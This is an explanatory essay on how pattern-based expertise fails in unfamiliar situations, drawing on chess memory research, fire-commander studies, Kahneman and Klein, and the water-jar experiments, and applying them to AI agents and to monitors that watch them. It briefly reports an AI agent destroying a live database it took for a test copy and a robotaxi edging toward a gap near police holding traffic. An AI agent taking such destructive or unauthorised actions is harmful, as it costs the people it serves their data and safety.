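# When AI agents that rely on learned patterns meet unfamiliar situations

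## Stored patterns and unfamiliar situations

Experienced people in many lines of work act well without comparing options at length. They recognise a situation as a kind they have met before, and a suitable action comes to mind as they do. AI agents depend on something comparable, because training leaves them with a vast number of links between what an input looks like and what usually follows. Such skill works as long as a new situation resembles earlier ones in the respects that matter. When the resemblance is only superficial, the same skill can produce a serious error, quickly and with no outward sign of doubt.

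On November 6, 2026, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 in California were holding all traffic behind their cars to clear debris from the road ahead, a routine procedure. A driverless Waymo taxi reached the stopped line, edged toward an opening near the patrol cars, paused, and returned to its lane after officers closed the gap, as Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Five days later, California's motor vehicle regulator restricted Waymo's freeway driving, chiefly because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

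The video of the encounter shows what the taxi did but not why. One possible explanation is that stationary cars with a gap beside them usually mean an obstruction that a driver may pass, but here they meant an order to wait. If so, nothing in the scene looked odd, and the usually correct response was wrong. This raises the questions of how far anyone can trust a system whose competence consists of such responses, and who would notice in time that one of them no longer applies.

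A pattern is a learned link between a recurring set of cues and what they usually mean or call for. A repertoire is all the patterns that a person or system has learned and can apply. A situation is unfamiliar when no pattern seems to match it, or when the patterns that seem to match lead to the wrong action. An unfamiliar situation can therefore look ordinary. A confident failure is a wrong action taken with no sign of doubt that an observer could act on.

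### What chess masters remember

The classic evidence that expertise rests on a store of patterns comes from chess. Between 1938 and 1943, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters, grandmasters and weaker players to think aloud while they chose a move. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978), the second English edition of his 1946 dissertation, reports that the masters found the good moves sooner but, contrary to his expectation, did not calculate further ahead than the weaker players.

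De Groot therefore studied the first seconds of thought. He showed four players a position from an unfamiliar game, usually for two to five seconds, then asked them to reproduce it from memory. Max Euwe, a former world champion, averaged 93 percent over fourteen positions. De Groot, who served as the master in his own experiment, averaged 91 percent, a regional champion 70 percent and a weaker club player just over 52 percent. The scoring gave some credit for remembered relations between pieces, so the percentages are not simple counts of correct squares, but the gap between the masters and the other two players is still wide.

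Such a gap could come from better memory in general or from better knowledge of chess. To separate these explanations, Chase and Simon added boards with the pieces shuffled at random in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They tested a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner. Each saw a board for five seconds, then rebuilt as much of it as he could on an empty board. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four. On the shuffled boards, playing strength made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

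Chase and Simon explained this by chunking. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers and recognises as one unit. Masters and beginners can both hold only a handful of chunks in short-term memory, but a master's chunk may be a castled king with its pawns, while a beginner's is a piece or two. Shuffling the pieces breaks up these groups, so the master has to remember single pieces, like everyone else.

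To identify the chunks, Chase and Simon filmed the players and measured the time between placing one piece and the next. In a companion task, the players copied a board that stayed in view, and the pieces they placed after a single glance were seldom more than two seconds apart. Chase and Simon therefore used a two-second pause as the boundary between chunks in the memory task too. The boundary was meaningful because pieces within one burst defended each other, stood side by side or shared a colour and type far more often than expected by chance, while pieces on either side of a pause were related at close to chance levels. The master's first chunk on middle-game boards averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three stereotyped kinds: pawn chains, castled-king positions and clusters of pieces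 of one colour.

The master also recalled more chunks than the other players, nearly eight against five or six, although Chase and Simon had expected from the theory that everyone would recall the same number. They suggested that he grouped chunks into even larger structures, or that he filled in part of the board from general knowledge of what such positions contain.

*Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) explains how the theory connects remembering a board position with knowing what to do in it. Each stored chunk acts as a condition, and recognising it on the board evokes an action. Estimates of how many configurations a grandmaster needs to store range from 10,000 to 100,000, and learning them takes at least ten years. In 1992, Herbert Simon concluded more generally that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", a line quoted in the lecture slides *Are Expertise and Intuition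 Related*.

Experts recall random material from their field better than novices do, although textbooks said for two decades that the advantage disappears, a claim Simon himself helped to correct. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected thirteen experiments in which players briefly saw shuffled boards. The strongest group beat the weakest in twelve of them, and the exception was the 1973 study, which had only one player at each level. Most of the individual differences had not reached statistical significance because both the differences and the samples were small. The advantage is slight, about one extra piece for every 400 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, compared with about five extra pieces on real positions. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across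 fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found that experts outdid novices on scrambled material in 49 of 55 experiments, in fields that included music and programming. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished null results.

Chunking explains this remaining advantage. A shuffled board will contain a few familiar groups of pieces by chance, and a player who has stored more groups will recognize more of them. In a memory test, a chance match can only help, because the pieces really are where the player says they are. It would help less in choosing a move, because the move linked to that group belongs to a different kind of game. The chess experiments show how much of expert skill depends on familiar structure, but they measured recall, so they don't show how badly an expert acts when the structure is misleading.

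### Where an AI agent keeps its patterns

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the usual tools, and uses "scaffolding" to mean the tools and the code that connects them to the model. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes its surroundings, plans, calls a tool, updates its memory and verifies the outcome. Whereas a chatbot's mistake produces poor text, an agent's can alter a file, a bank balance or the course of a car, and the agent's next step starts from the altered state.

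An agent can store learned patterns in three places. Most are in the trained model, spread over billions of numerical weights that training has adjusted and that normally stay fixed while the agent works. Nobody can read a pattern directly from these weights. Other patterns are stored as routines. A developer, or the agent itself, goes through example runs of a task, extracts the sequence of steps that worked and saves it as instructions or code for reuse. An agent that handles refunds might acquire a fixed procedure of looking up the order, checking the date and issuing the payment. Many agents also keep a written memory of past cases and retrieve the entries most similar to the current one. A person can read, correct or delete a routine or a memory entry, but both can go out of date while the agent continues to apply them.

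An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the model's training data. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) defines a test as out-of-distribution when *p*<sub>test</sub> ≠ *p*<sub>train</sub>, meaning that its inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs. Outsiders can seldom check this for a large language model, because its training data are vast and mostly undisclosed. Pleiss and colleagues, who found that such models play worse as chess positions become less familiar, instead estimated how far each type of position was from the training data. They counted a position as well known if it occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. At the opposite extreme, they placed pieces on random squares, much as Chase and Simon had done. Between these extremes, they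 used positions that were missing from the database but still looked like a normal game.

Those intermediate positions show why "out-of-distribution" and "unfamiliar" need separate definitions. A model can handle a position it has never seen by using a pattern it learned elsewhere. An input can also look just like the training data while a fact outside the input makes the usual action wrong.

### Strange, deceptively ordinary, and hard

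Discussions of the subject often run together three sorts of trouble that call for different remedies.

Some situations look strange but are harmless. For example, an agent that processes invoices may receive one with an unusual layout, in an alphabet that was rare in its training data. The total is still at the bottom and the usual action, entering it, is still correct. Alerting the operator to every odd layout would waste their time.

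Other situations are familiar but still hard. A chess player may recognise at once what kind of endgame he is in and what to aim for, yet need half an hour to calculate the moves. If he fails, the likely causes are a slip or a shortage of time. The patterns he had learned gave him the right aim, so his failure is not evidence that the endgame was unfamiliar to him.

Some unfamiliar situations look ordinary. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (the quoted words mean "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic, mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. The agent admitted the error afterwards, but backups saved only part of the data. Wiping a database is a normal step in software testing, and a test copy can look exactly like the original.

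De Groot met a small example of this in his own experiment. His wife, who was showing him the positions, had mistakenly put a black pawn on a square where a bishop belonged. De Groot saw the board for seven seconds and afterwards could not say where Black's bishop was. Relying on his knowledge of normal games, he reasoned that Black could not be a whole piece down in a serious game, so the bishop had to be somewhere, and he went through the possible squares one by one. He had sensed that something was wrong with the position, but he asked about a different square. He also allowed, without much conviction, that the bishop might not be there at all.

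The most dangerous situations for a system that works by matching patterns are those that look ordinary but aren't. A strange input matches stored patterns poorly, which the system or an observer could measure. A hard problem tends to show up as slow progress. But when a situation closely matches the wrong pattern, the system acts as smoothly as it does on a normal day, and a check for oddities won't detect the mistake.

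### Measuring whether confidence means anything

An agent could still give a warning if its confidence dropped before it failed. Researchers judge stated confidence by two separate standards, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and states beforehand how likely it is to succeed at each.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
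| Stated confidence (%) | 99 | 97 | 95 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 85 | 83 | 81 | 80 |
| Success | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at about 80 percent of the tasks where its confidence is 80 percent, and the same holds at every other level. Ten tasks are too few to check each level, but the averages show that the agent is overconfident by 29 points. Its mean confidence in the table is 89 percent, and it succeeded at six of the ten tasks.

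AUROC measures whether confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The failure at 97 percent ranks below only one success, the failure at 88 below four, the one at 83 below five and the one at 80 below all six. That gives 16 pairs in the right order out of 24, and an AUROC of 0.67. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of successes above it against the share of failures above it, and the area beneath comes to the same number.)

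Neither measure implies the other. Subtracting 29 points from every figure in the table would make the average confidence exactly right but leave the AUROC at 0.67, because the order would not change. An agent that answered "60 percent" on all ten tasks would be perfectly calibrated on them, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and its answers would not help an operator decide which tasks to check. With the original figures, an operator who reviewed everything below 90 percent would check five tasks and catch three of the four failures, but would miss the confident failure at 97 percent, which a respectable average score can hide.

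### The points in dispute

The oldest of the disagreements is about whether people can tell when a pattern they recognise doesn't fit the situation. In the psychologist Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decision making, experts take the first workable action they recognise and check it by imagining the result. Klein holds that experts often notice when a pattern has stopped fitting. Critics of expert intuition reply that a false match can feel just like a true one.

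A second dispute, which concerns only AI agents, is whether they can work out answers that no learned pattern supplies. Agents limited to learned patterns will keep failing in unfamiliar situations, however many patterns they learn. But if the stronger agents can work out such answers, the analogy with the chess master on a shuffled board is wrong in an important respect.

If operators cannot rely on an agent to doubt itself, they may use a monitor, a separate check that watches the agent's inputs, actions or internal signals and raises an alarm. It is still uncertain whether any monitor can detect an unfamiliar situation that looks ordinary before the agent acts on it.

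## The view that experts notice when a pattern stops fitting

Researchers in naturalistic decision making study experienced people doing their own jobs, rather than students in a laboratory. Gary Klein, the field's best-known figure, argues for trusting expert recognition. In his view, an expert who recognises a situation knows both what to do and what should happen next. If something else happens, the expert notices, and the surprise is a reason to stop and look again.

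### Twenty-six fire commanders

In 1985 the US Army Research Institute paid Klein's company to find out how people make decisions when they have very little time and lives are at stake. The company chose to study fire officers. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years of experience and a minimum of 12. Each interview took about two hours and usually dealt with one incident that was unusual or had tested the officer's command. The officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then went back over it, built a timeline, and asked what the officer had seen, known and wanted at each point. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes a developed form of this procedure, the critical decision method.

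The 32 incident accounts contained 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. Few of the officers had experienced them as choices. When an officer could think of no alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, or suggested an option themselves. Klein's team had guessed that commanders under pressure would compare only two options at a time. They had thought this hypothesis radical, but it proved too conservative. At most decision points, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what it called for, usually in less than a minute. Commanders seldom thought of a particular earlier fire, but one officer saw a billboard above a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had collapsed, and had the crowd move back.

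Published counts from this study differ, mainly because one fire at an oil pumping station was so large that the researchers counted it as three incidents.

| How the officer settled the matter | All incidents | Pumping station | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation | 127 | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Constructed a new option | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 156 | 22 | 134 |

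The report's summary uses the first column of figures, which gives recognition in 81 percent of cases and comparison in just under 12 percent. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, published by Klein's present company, ShadowBox Training, uses the last column, which gives 87 percent (117 out of 134). The primer adds that most of the remaining decisions came from the pumping station, but in the original figures only 12 of the 29 did. The 1988 report also has a smaller discrepancy, with 16 comparisons in its discussion section and 18 in its tables. The report does not explain this difference, which does not affect the main finding.

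Leaving out the pumping station matters here because it was the one incident that the commanders' learned patterns did not cover. A storage tank had ruptured in midwinter and the oil had caught fire, sending flames more than 50 feet high. There was no water at the site and very little foam. The local fire chiefs had never seen anything like it. They argued over options for two days, took the third day off to plan, and then brought in consultants who had fought such fires and saw at once what to do. "Our heads were like stone," the commander said. These men knew that their experience had not prepared them for this fire, which counts in Klein's favour. But nothing about the fire looked ordinary, so it was easy to notice that it was unfamiliar.

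Recognition was less dominant in the studies that followed. The original count included trivial decisions. When Klein's group looked only at non-routine command decisions, recognition accounted for 58 percent among expert fire commanders and 46 percent among novices. The share was 51 percent for commanders at forest fires, 60 percent for design engineers under no time pressure, and 42 percent for tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training. These figures appear in Klein's chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), where a decision counted as analytical if there was any sign that someone had contrasted two options.

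### From recognition to action

The same chapter describes the model of recognition-primed decision making. In this model, an expert who recognises a situation also knows which cues to watch, what to expect, which goals are achievable, and what action is typical.

One commander in the study answered a call about a suspected basement fire in a four-storey apartment building. He saw no smoke at the front, but in the basement he found the laundry chute in flames and recognised a new fire climbing a vertical shaft. The relevant cue was now how far up the shaft the fire had got. He expected his crews could get above it in time, his goal was to put it out before it spread, and the typical action was to send hoses to the first and second floors. In the simplest form of the model, the commander acts at this point without further thought.

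The crews reported that the fire had already passed the second floor. The commander walked back to the front and saw smoke coming from under the eaves. This was not what he had expected, so he had to work out what was going on. He pictured the fire reaching the fourth floor and pushing smoke along the corridor, which explained what he saw. He now saw the front stairway, which he had ignored until then, as the main escape route. He gave up fighting the fire, ordered a search for residents and called for a second unit. Everyone got out, though the building was lost.

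Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, describes this kind of diagnosis as building a story. When the evidence does not fit the story, the firefighter needs a new one. The commander at the apartment building changed his action because he had revised his view of the situation, and he never weighed one plan against another.

If there is time, the expert also checks the action by mental simulation, Klein's term for imagining the result. If the imagined action works, the expert carries it out. If not, the expert changes it or moves on to the next most typical action. Another commander in the 1985 study took less than a minute to work out how to secure a semi-conscious woman who was lying face down on the supports of a sign below a highway overpass. He imagined turning her over to attach the standard harness, which fastens from the front, but rejected the idea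 because it would endanger her and his crew. A second standard device, a strap, had the same drawback. He then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. It fastens from behind, so he sent for it.

The belt was cut to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so the slender woman slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. When he mentally simulated the rescue, he had caught the faults he could picture, but he had not foreseen that the belt would be too big for her.

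### The kitchen fire

*Sources of Power* (Klein, 1998) contains the best-known example of a failed expectation. A lieutenant leads his crew into a one-storey house to put out a fire in the kitchen at the back. They spray it, but it flares up again. They try again with the same result, and retreat a few steps. The lieutenant begins to feel that something is wrong, though he can't say what, and orders everyone out. As soon as they leave, the floor where they had been standing collapses. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know about.

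The lieutenant credited a sixth sense, but under questioning he recalled three observations that did not fit together. Water had not weakened the fire as it should have, the living room was hotter than a small kitchen fire could have made it, and it was very quiet, though a fire that hot is normally noisy. A fire beneath the floor explains all three, since the water could not reach it, its heat rose into the room, and the floor muffled the sound. The lieutenant did not work this out at the time, but he knew that a kitchen fire does not behave like that, so he got his crew out.

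The original account in the 1988 report differs from the book's version. The officer is a captain, the house has two and a half storeys, and the fire had happened ten years before the interview. He ordered his men out because of the heat and the quiet. When they shouted that a firefighter was missing, he stayed behind to look for the man, whom he had sent outside for a rest. The captain was at a window when the floor of the next room collapsed, and he escaped by jumping out. The water, the heat and the quiet appear in both versions, so the example still illustrates the model, but the book overstates how smoothly the alarm worked.

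An expectation must be specific before events can contradict it. In the same study, a commander fighting a fire at a plastics factory aimed his hoses at what he took to be its source. Water on the source should turn the smoke whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. When the smoke hadn't changed after about half a minute, he began to suspect, correctly, that the fire was burning somewhere further inside. He knew which sign to look for, how it should change and how long to wait. A less experienced officer who expected only that water would help might have kept spraying. As Klein notes in *Sources of Power*, novices have trouble forming expectations at all, and they are not surprised, as experts are, when something that should have happened doesn't.

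The same requirement applies to an AI agent's stored routines. A refund procedure, for example, may list the steps but not the result each one should produce. The agent could then follow every step correctly without noticing that the procedure doesn't fit the situation. To notice, it needs to compare each step's actual result with an expected result recorded in the procedure.

Violated expectations are central to the model, but they were rare in the data Klein's team used to build it. Only three of the 156 decision points involved a mismatch that led the commander to reassess the situation. According to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on Gary Klein's website, the model's most critical assertion is that the first option an experienced person thinks of is likely to be plausible. The fireground study provides far more evidence on this claim than on how reliably experts notice a misfit.

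### Noticing trouble and explaining it away

Klein's group later studied problem detection, the moment when someone first becomes concerned that events are going wrong. Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) began with 52 incidents. For *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004), the group went through more than 1,000 accounts from earlier projects on nurses, weather forecasters, naval officers and others, and also interviewed five wildland firefighters and three surgeons.

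Klein and his co-authors criticize a 1986 model by the management scholar D. A. Cowan, in which people notice a problem only after small discrepancies between what they observe and what they want to observe add up past a threshold. They object that what counts as a discrepancy depends on what the observer knows and expects.

They illustrate this with two nurses and a premature baby. An experienced nurse was walking past an incubator when she noticed the baby's colour. The skin was mottled and the belly slightly rounded. She found that a heel puncture made several minutes earlier for a blood test was still bleeding, and that the baby's temperature had fallen over four successive readings. She told the doctor that they were "in big trouble", and he started antibiotics immediately. The trainee she was instructing, who was looking after the baby, had also seen the temperature fall, but she thought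 the baby was cold and turned up the heat in the incubator. Her instructor took the same readings as a sign of infection. The trainee had the data that Cowan's model requires but did not recognise what the discrepancies meant together, while her instructor was worried at first glance, before she had accumulated any discrepancies.

A second case in the same paper fits Klein's view less well, because it shows that the knowledge experts use to notice a misfit can also lead them to explain it away. Klein and his colleagues pass over it as too straightforward to be of interest. In a naval exercise, the commander of a cruiser expected a raid by about 40 aircraft, but only six appeared on the radar. Large raids often arrive in groups of six to eight, so he took these for the leading group and sent four aircraft to meet them. They were a decoy. The main raid, more than 30 aircraft, came from another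 direction, and the cruiser detected it too late to intercept it at a safe distance. The commander was experienced and had a definite expectation, but his knowledge of raids gave him a good reason why the first number he saw should be small.

Klein recognizes this danger. *Sources of Power* describes people who notice each warning sign but find a separate reason to dismiss it. The decision researcher Marvin Cohen, on whom Klein draws, argues that this is often sensible, because a slight discrepancy may just be bad data. Cohen also believes that the process usually corrects itself. The explanations grow more complicated until the strain becomes too great and the person looks for a different account, a moment he calls snap-back. Until another account is available, though, people keep patching the old one, and they easily lose track of how much they have explained away. Snap-back also depends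 on discrepancies accumulating to a threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the later attack on Cowan. Perhaps a sharp misfit can alarm an expert at once, while a series of weak ones has to build up.

Klein separately reviewed 25 decisions that his group had labelled as poor. Lack of experience was by far the most common cause. The other causes were late information and decision makers explaining away each clue even though they had all the information. This ranking gives limited support to Klein's view that the remedy for bad intuition is usually more experience, because it is easy to find a gap in someone's experience once a decision has gone wrong.

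Klein also recommends exercises that force people to question their own reading of a situation, which suggests that experts don't always notice unprompted when a pattern stops fitting. In one exercise, officers learn from an imaginary crystal ball that their explanation is wrong, but not why, and have to find another that fits the same evidence. In another, the premortem, planners imagine that their plan has failed months from now and explain how. Klein reports that the premortem seems to lower people's confidence in the plan.

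### How far to trust the experts' own accounts

Nearly all of this evidence consists of experts' recollections, and it doesn't show how often experts notice that a pattern has stopped fitting. Measuring that would require collecting occasions when a pattern stopped fitting and counting how many the experts noticed. Klein's interviewers collected memorable incidents from people who were alive and still respected in their jobs. A commander who felt nothing odd in a hot, quiet living room might not have lived to give an interview, and most of the crew at Mann Gulch, a 1949 Montana wildfire, died and could never be interviewed. The interviews are not all success stories. Five of the 32 fireground incidents had disappointing outcomes, and more than half of the nurses in one project wept as they remembered babies who had died, close calls or signs they had missed. But the fireground team was studying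 how commanders made decisions and did not score whether those decisions were correct.

Experts can also be wrong about what they noticed. In 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, Michael Riley, the air defence officer of the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, saw a radar contact leave the Kuwaiti coast. Within about five seconds he believed it was an Iraqi Silkworm missile, although it could have been an American A-6 aircraft, which flies at the same speed and looks the same on radar. He waited about 40 seconds for an altitude reading before he shot it down, and it was a Silkworm. Riley later told Klein that the contact had seemed to accelerate. The radar recording showed a constant speed, and Riley had seen only two sweeps, which were too few to judge acceleration.

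An analyst, Rob Ellis, found a more likely explanation. A missile flies lower than an aircraft, so radar clutter near the coast hides it for longer, and it first appears farther out to sea. Riley was used to seeing aircraft appear at a certain distance, and this contact didn't fit that pattern. When he heard the theory, he agreed that it might be correct. If it is, he noticed a real misfit but explained it wrongly. The case supports Klein's claim that experts can detect misfits without knowing how. It also shows why an interview alone cannot establish which cue an expert responded to.

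Riley would have seemed just as certain if the contact had been an aircraft. He was expecting a missile that morning and had warned his crew twice. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes became convinced that a contact was an F-14 fighter, and Klein writes that this assumption influenced everything they thought about it afterwards. The contact was an airliner, and they shot it down. Riley did at least hold his fire until he had a measurement that could have proved him wrong.

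Klein's school has several answers to the doubts about its method. The fireground interviewers first pressed for signs of deliberation and looked for other explanations only when they found none, so any bias should have produced more reports of comparing options, yet the officers firmly denied doing so. Hard cases should also have produced more deliberation than ordinary ones. Klein responds to the suggestion that commanders compare options unconsciously by saying that nobody can prove a negative and that the burden of proof lies with those who make the claim. These are good answers about whether experts compare options, but they don't show how often experts fail to notice a misfit, because officers cannot report warning signs they never noticed.

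The researchers claim less for their data than some of their readers do. Klein and colleagues wrote in 1988 that "we do not present our data as firm evidence supporting our model", and offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses. The problem detection paper treats its incidents the same way and contains no frequency counts.

The school's wider reply is that laboratory studies of faulty intuition test the wrong people. ShadowBox Training argues that students who face an artificial problem have had no chance to learn its patterns, so their errors are weak evidence about the intuition of a fire commander with 20 years of service. The argument is persuasive, but it implies that experts can be expected to notice a misfit only where they have had enough practice, with clear enough feedback, to learn what normally happens. Klein himself set out this condition in a 2009 paper with the psychologist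 Daniel Kahneman.

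## The view that feeling sure says little about being right

Kahneman came to the subject through his own failure. In the mid-1950s he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army's psychological research unit and predicted how well they would do. He felt that he had got to know each candidate, but the training school's results showed that such predictions were almost worthless. Even then, he found the next candidate as easy to read as the last. He later called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts the episode and contrasts it with Klein's first encounter with successful fire commanders.

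### Why a wrong answer can feel right

The school that Kahneman founded with Amos Tversky studies heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that usually work, and the biases, or systematic errors, they produce. In one of its best-known puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone who is asked the price of the ball immediately thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard get it wrong, as do about 90 percent at some less selective ones.

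Checking the first answer takes a few seconds, but many intelligent people don't do it because nothing about the answer prompts them to. Right and wrong intuitions both come from memory, and both come to mind as a single response with no sign of its source. Kahneman and Klein write that "no subjective marker" separates correct intuitions from those produced by a poor shortcut.

Confidence comes largely from how well the available information fits together, regardless of its quality. Suppose a manager interviews an applicant who is well dressed, fluent and at ease. The manager feels sure because the three impressions agree, but they overlap heavily and may reveal little about how the applicant will do the job. The naval commander who mistook six radar contacts for the front of a large raid was in a similar position, since his explanation accounted for everything he could see.

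The school's evidence comes from professionals as well as from students solving puzzles. In a 1970 paper, Goldberg used the judgments of 29 clinicians who had decided from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated how they weighed the test scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. This is probably because people can reach different conclusions from the same information on different days. Presumably the clinician finds each conclusion convincing at the time.

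Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that people who are 90 percent confident in a prediction are typically right about 70 percent of the time. Such confidence is poorly calibrated, but it could still help distinguish good judgments from bad ones. AUROC measures how well it does so. Kahneman and Klein claim only that the correlation between confidence and accuracy "is not consistently high". Confidence may therefore carry some information, but too little to justify trusting a judgment just because the person who made it is sure.

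### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

Kahneman and Klein spent several years looking for where they disagreed, and found that they agreed on most things. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, and they derived two conditions for skilled intuition from it. First, the environment must be regular enough that observable cues predict what will happen. Second, the expert must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

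A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires, so his sense of danger deserves some trust. A trader's feeling about a share price deserves very little trust, because the price already reflects any public information that could have predicted it. Skill can still develop in an environment that is regular but uncertain, such as poker, where players lose many hands they played well but good bets pay off over time.

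People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with unwashed hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. He got regular feedback, and it seemed to prove him right. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

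The conditions apply to tasks rather than whole professions. In a 1992 review, James Shanteau listed occupations in which experience produces expertise, among them livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, and others in which it does not, such as stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be expert at checking unpaid bills but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. It helps explain overconfidence, because someone who is often right about one part of a job can feel just as sure about another part they have never had a chance to learn. Neither the professional nor an observer can easily see where the expertise ends.

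An outsider can check both conditions without asking how sure the expert feels. Kahneman and Klein recommend doing so because they conclude that even experts lack the insight into their own minds to know whether an intuition rests on a learned pattern or on a shortcut. They agree that genuine experts can be good at the separate skill of detecting a misfit in the outside world, as when a commander notices that the smoke has not changed colour.

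This partly reconciles Klein's alert commanders with Kahneman's deluded interviewers. But when an unfamiliar situation looks ordinary, the expert has no mismatch to notice and cannot rely on feeling confident as a sign of being right.

### What Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about

Kahneman and Klein had different hunches about how often intuition fails, and the paper contains no figure that could settle this. They also had different professionals in mind. Klein was thinking of people who do the same task all the time, such as putting out fires, and sometimes meet a strange case. He holds that recognising the case as strange is part of their expertise. Kahneman was thinking of financial analysts and psychotherapists who apply their knowledge to questions it cannot answer, and whose long-term mistakes are discovered late or never.

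Klein and Kahneman also judge expertise by different standards. Klein's school compares professionals with the best people in the field, while Kahneman's compares them with the best use anyone could make of the same information, often by a formula. A doctor can therefore be an expert by Klein's standard and still fall short of Kahneman's. A review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, compared clinical judgment with formulas or mechanical rules. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in eight, and the two were about equal in 65. Kahneman and Klein both accept that formulas tend to win where cues are weak, because formulas use those cues consistently. When an organisation has trouble introducing a formula, Kahneman tends to see the trouble as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein tends to see it as a reason to doubt formal methods.

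They describe the sharpest differences as emotional. Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident experts embarrassed, and Klein still recoils from the word "bias".

### Luchins and the water jars

Kahneman and Klein hold that the processes behind faulty intuitions operate only where people lack skill, since people with a skilled response will use it. Older research suggests that a skilled response can itself cause problems. In the Einstellung effect (German for a mental set), a familiar solution comes to mind first and blocks a better one.

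The American psychologist Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that people who have practised one method can miss a simpler one. He used problems about imaginary water jars. In one, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solver fills the 127-unit jar, then pours from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice. After several problems that needed the same steps, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. More than 80 percent of the participants missed the short method, according to *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008).

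Overlooking the short method does little harm when the long one also works. Shulman's *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951) points out that a practised solver needs only seconds for the long method and might lose time by stopping to look for another. Overlooking the short method is harder to excuse on the next problem, because only the short method solves it. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, for example, the long method gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives the answer. On the problem of this kind, 64 percent of the practised group failed, compared with 5 percent of people who had not practised.

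Luchins believed that the number of practice problems made no difference beyond the first. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* by giving 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems. Of the students given none, 95 percent solved the problem that required the short method, compared with 43 percent of those given 40. Students became faster at the practised method even as they became less likely to find the short one. The groups were small, averaging about 14 students, and almost everyone still solved the problem after five or ten practice problems, so the harm seems to have come only with more practice.

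Students who have just learned a trick are not experts, and Klein's objection to artificial tasks fully applies to studies of them. A fairer test would use people with years of practice, on tasks from their own field.

### The mate that chess masters missed

Chess satisfies both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Its rules never change, and players learn from thousands of games with clear results. Bilalić and his co-authors asked 34 strong players to think aloud while they looked for the shortest win in a position, with no time limit. One winning line was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every good player knows. In it, White sacrifices the queen so that Black's own pieces trap the king. A less familiar line gave mate in three moves.

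Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter mate. All six grandmasters found the three-move mate, but only half of the international masters, two of the 11 masters and none of the 11 candidate masters did. The researchers then moved one black bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Every player who had missed the three-move mate now found it, so they had already known enough to find it the first time.

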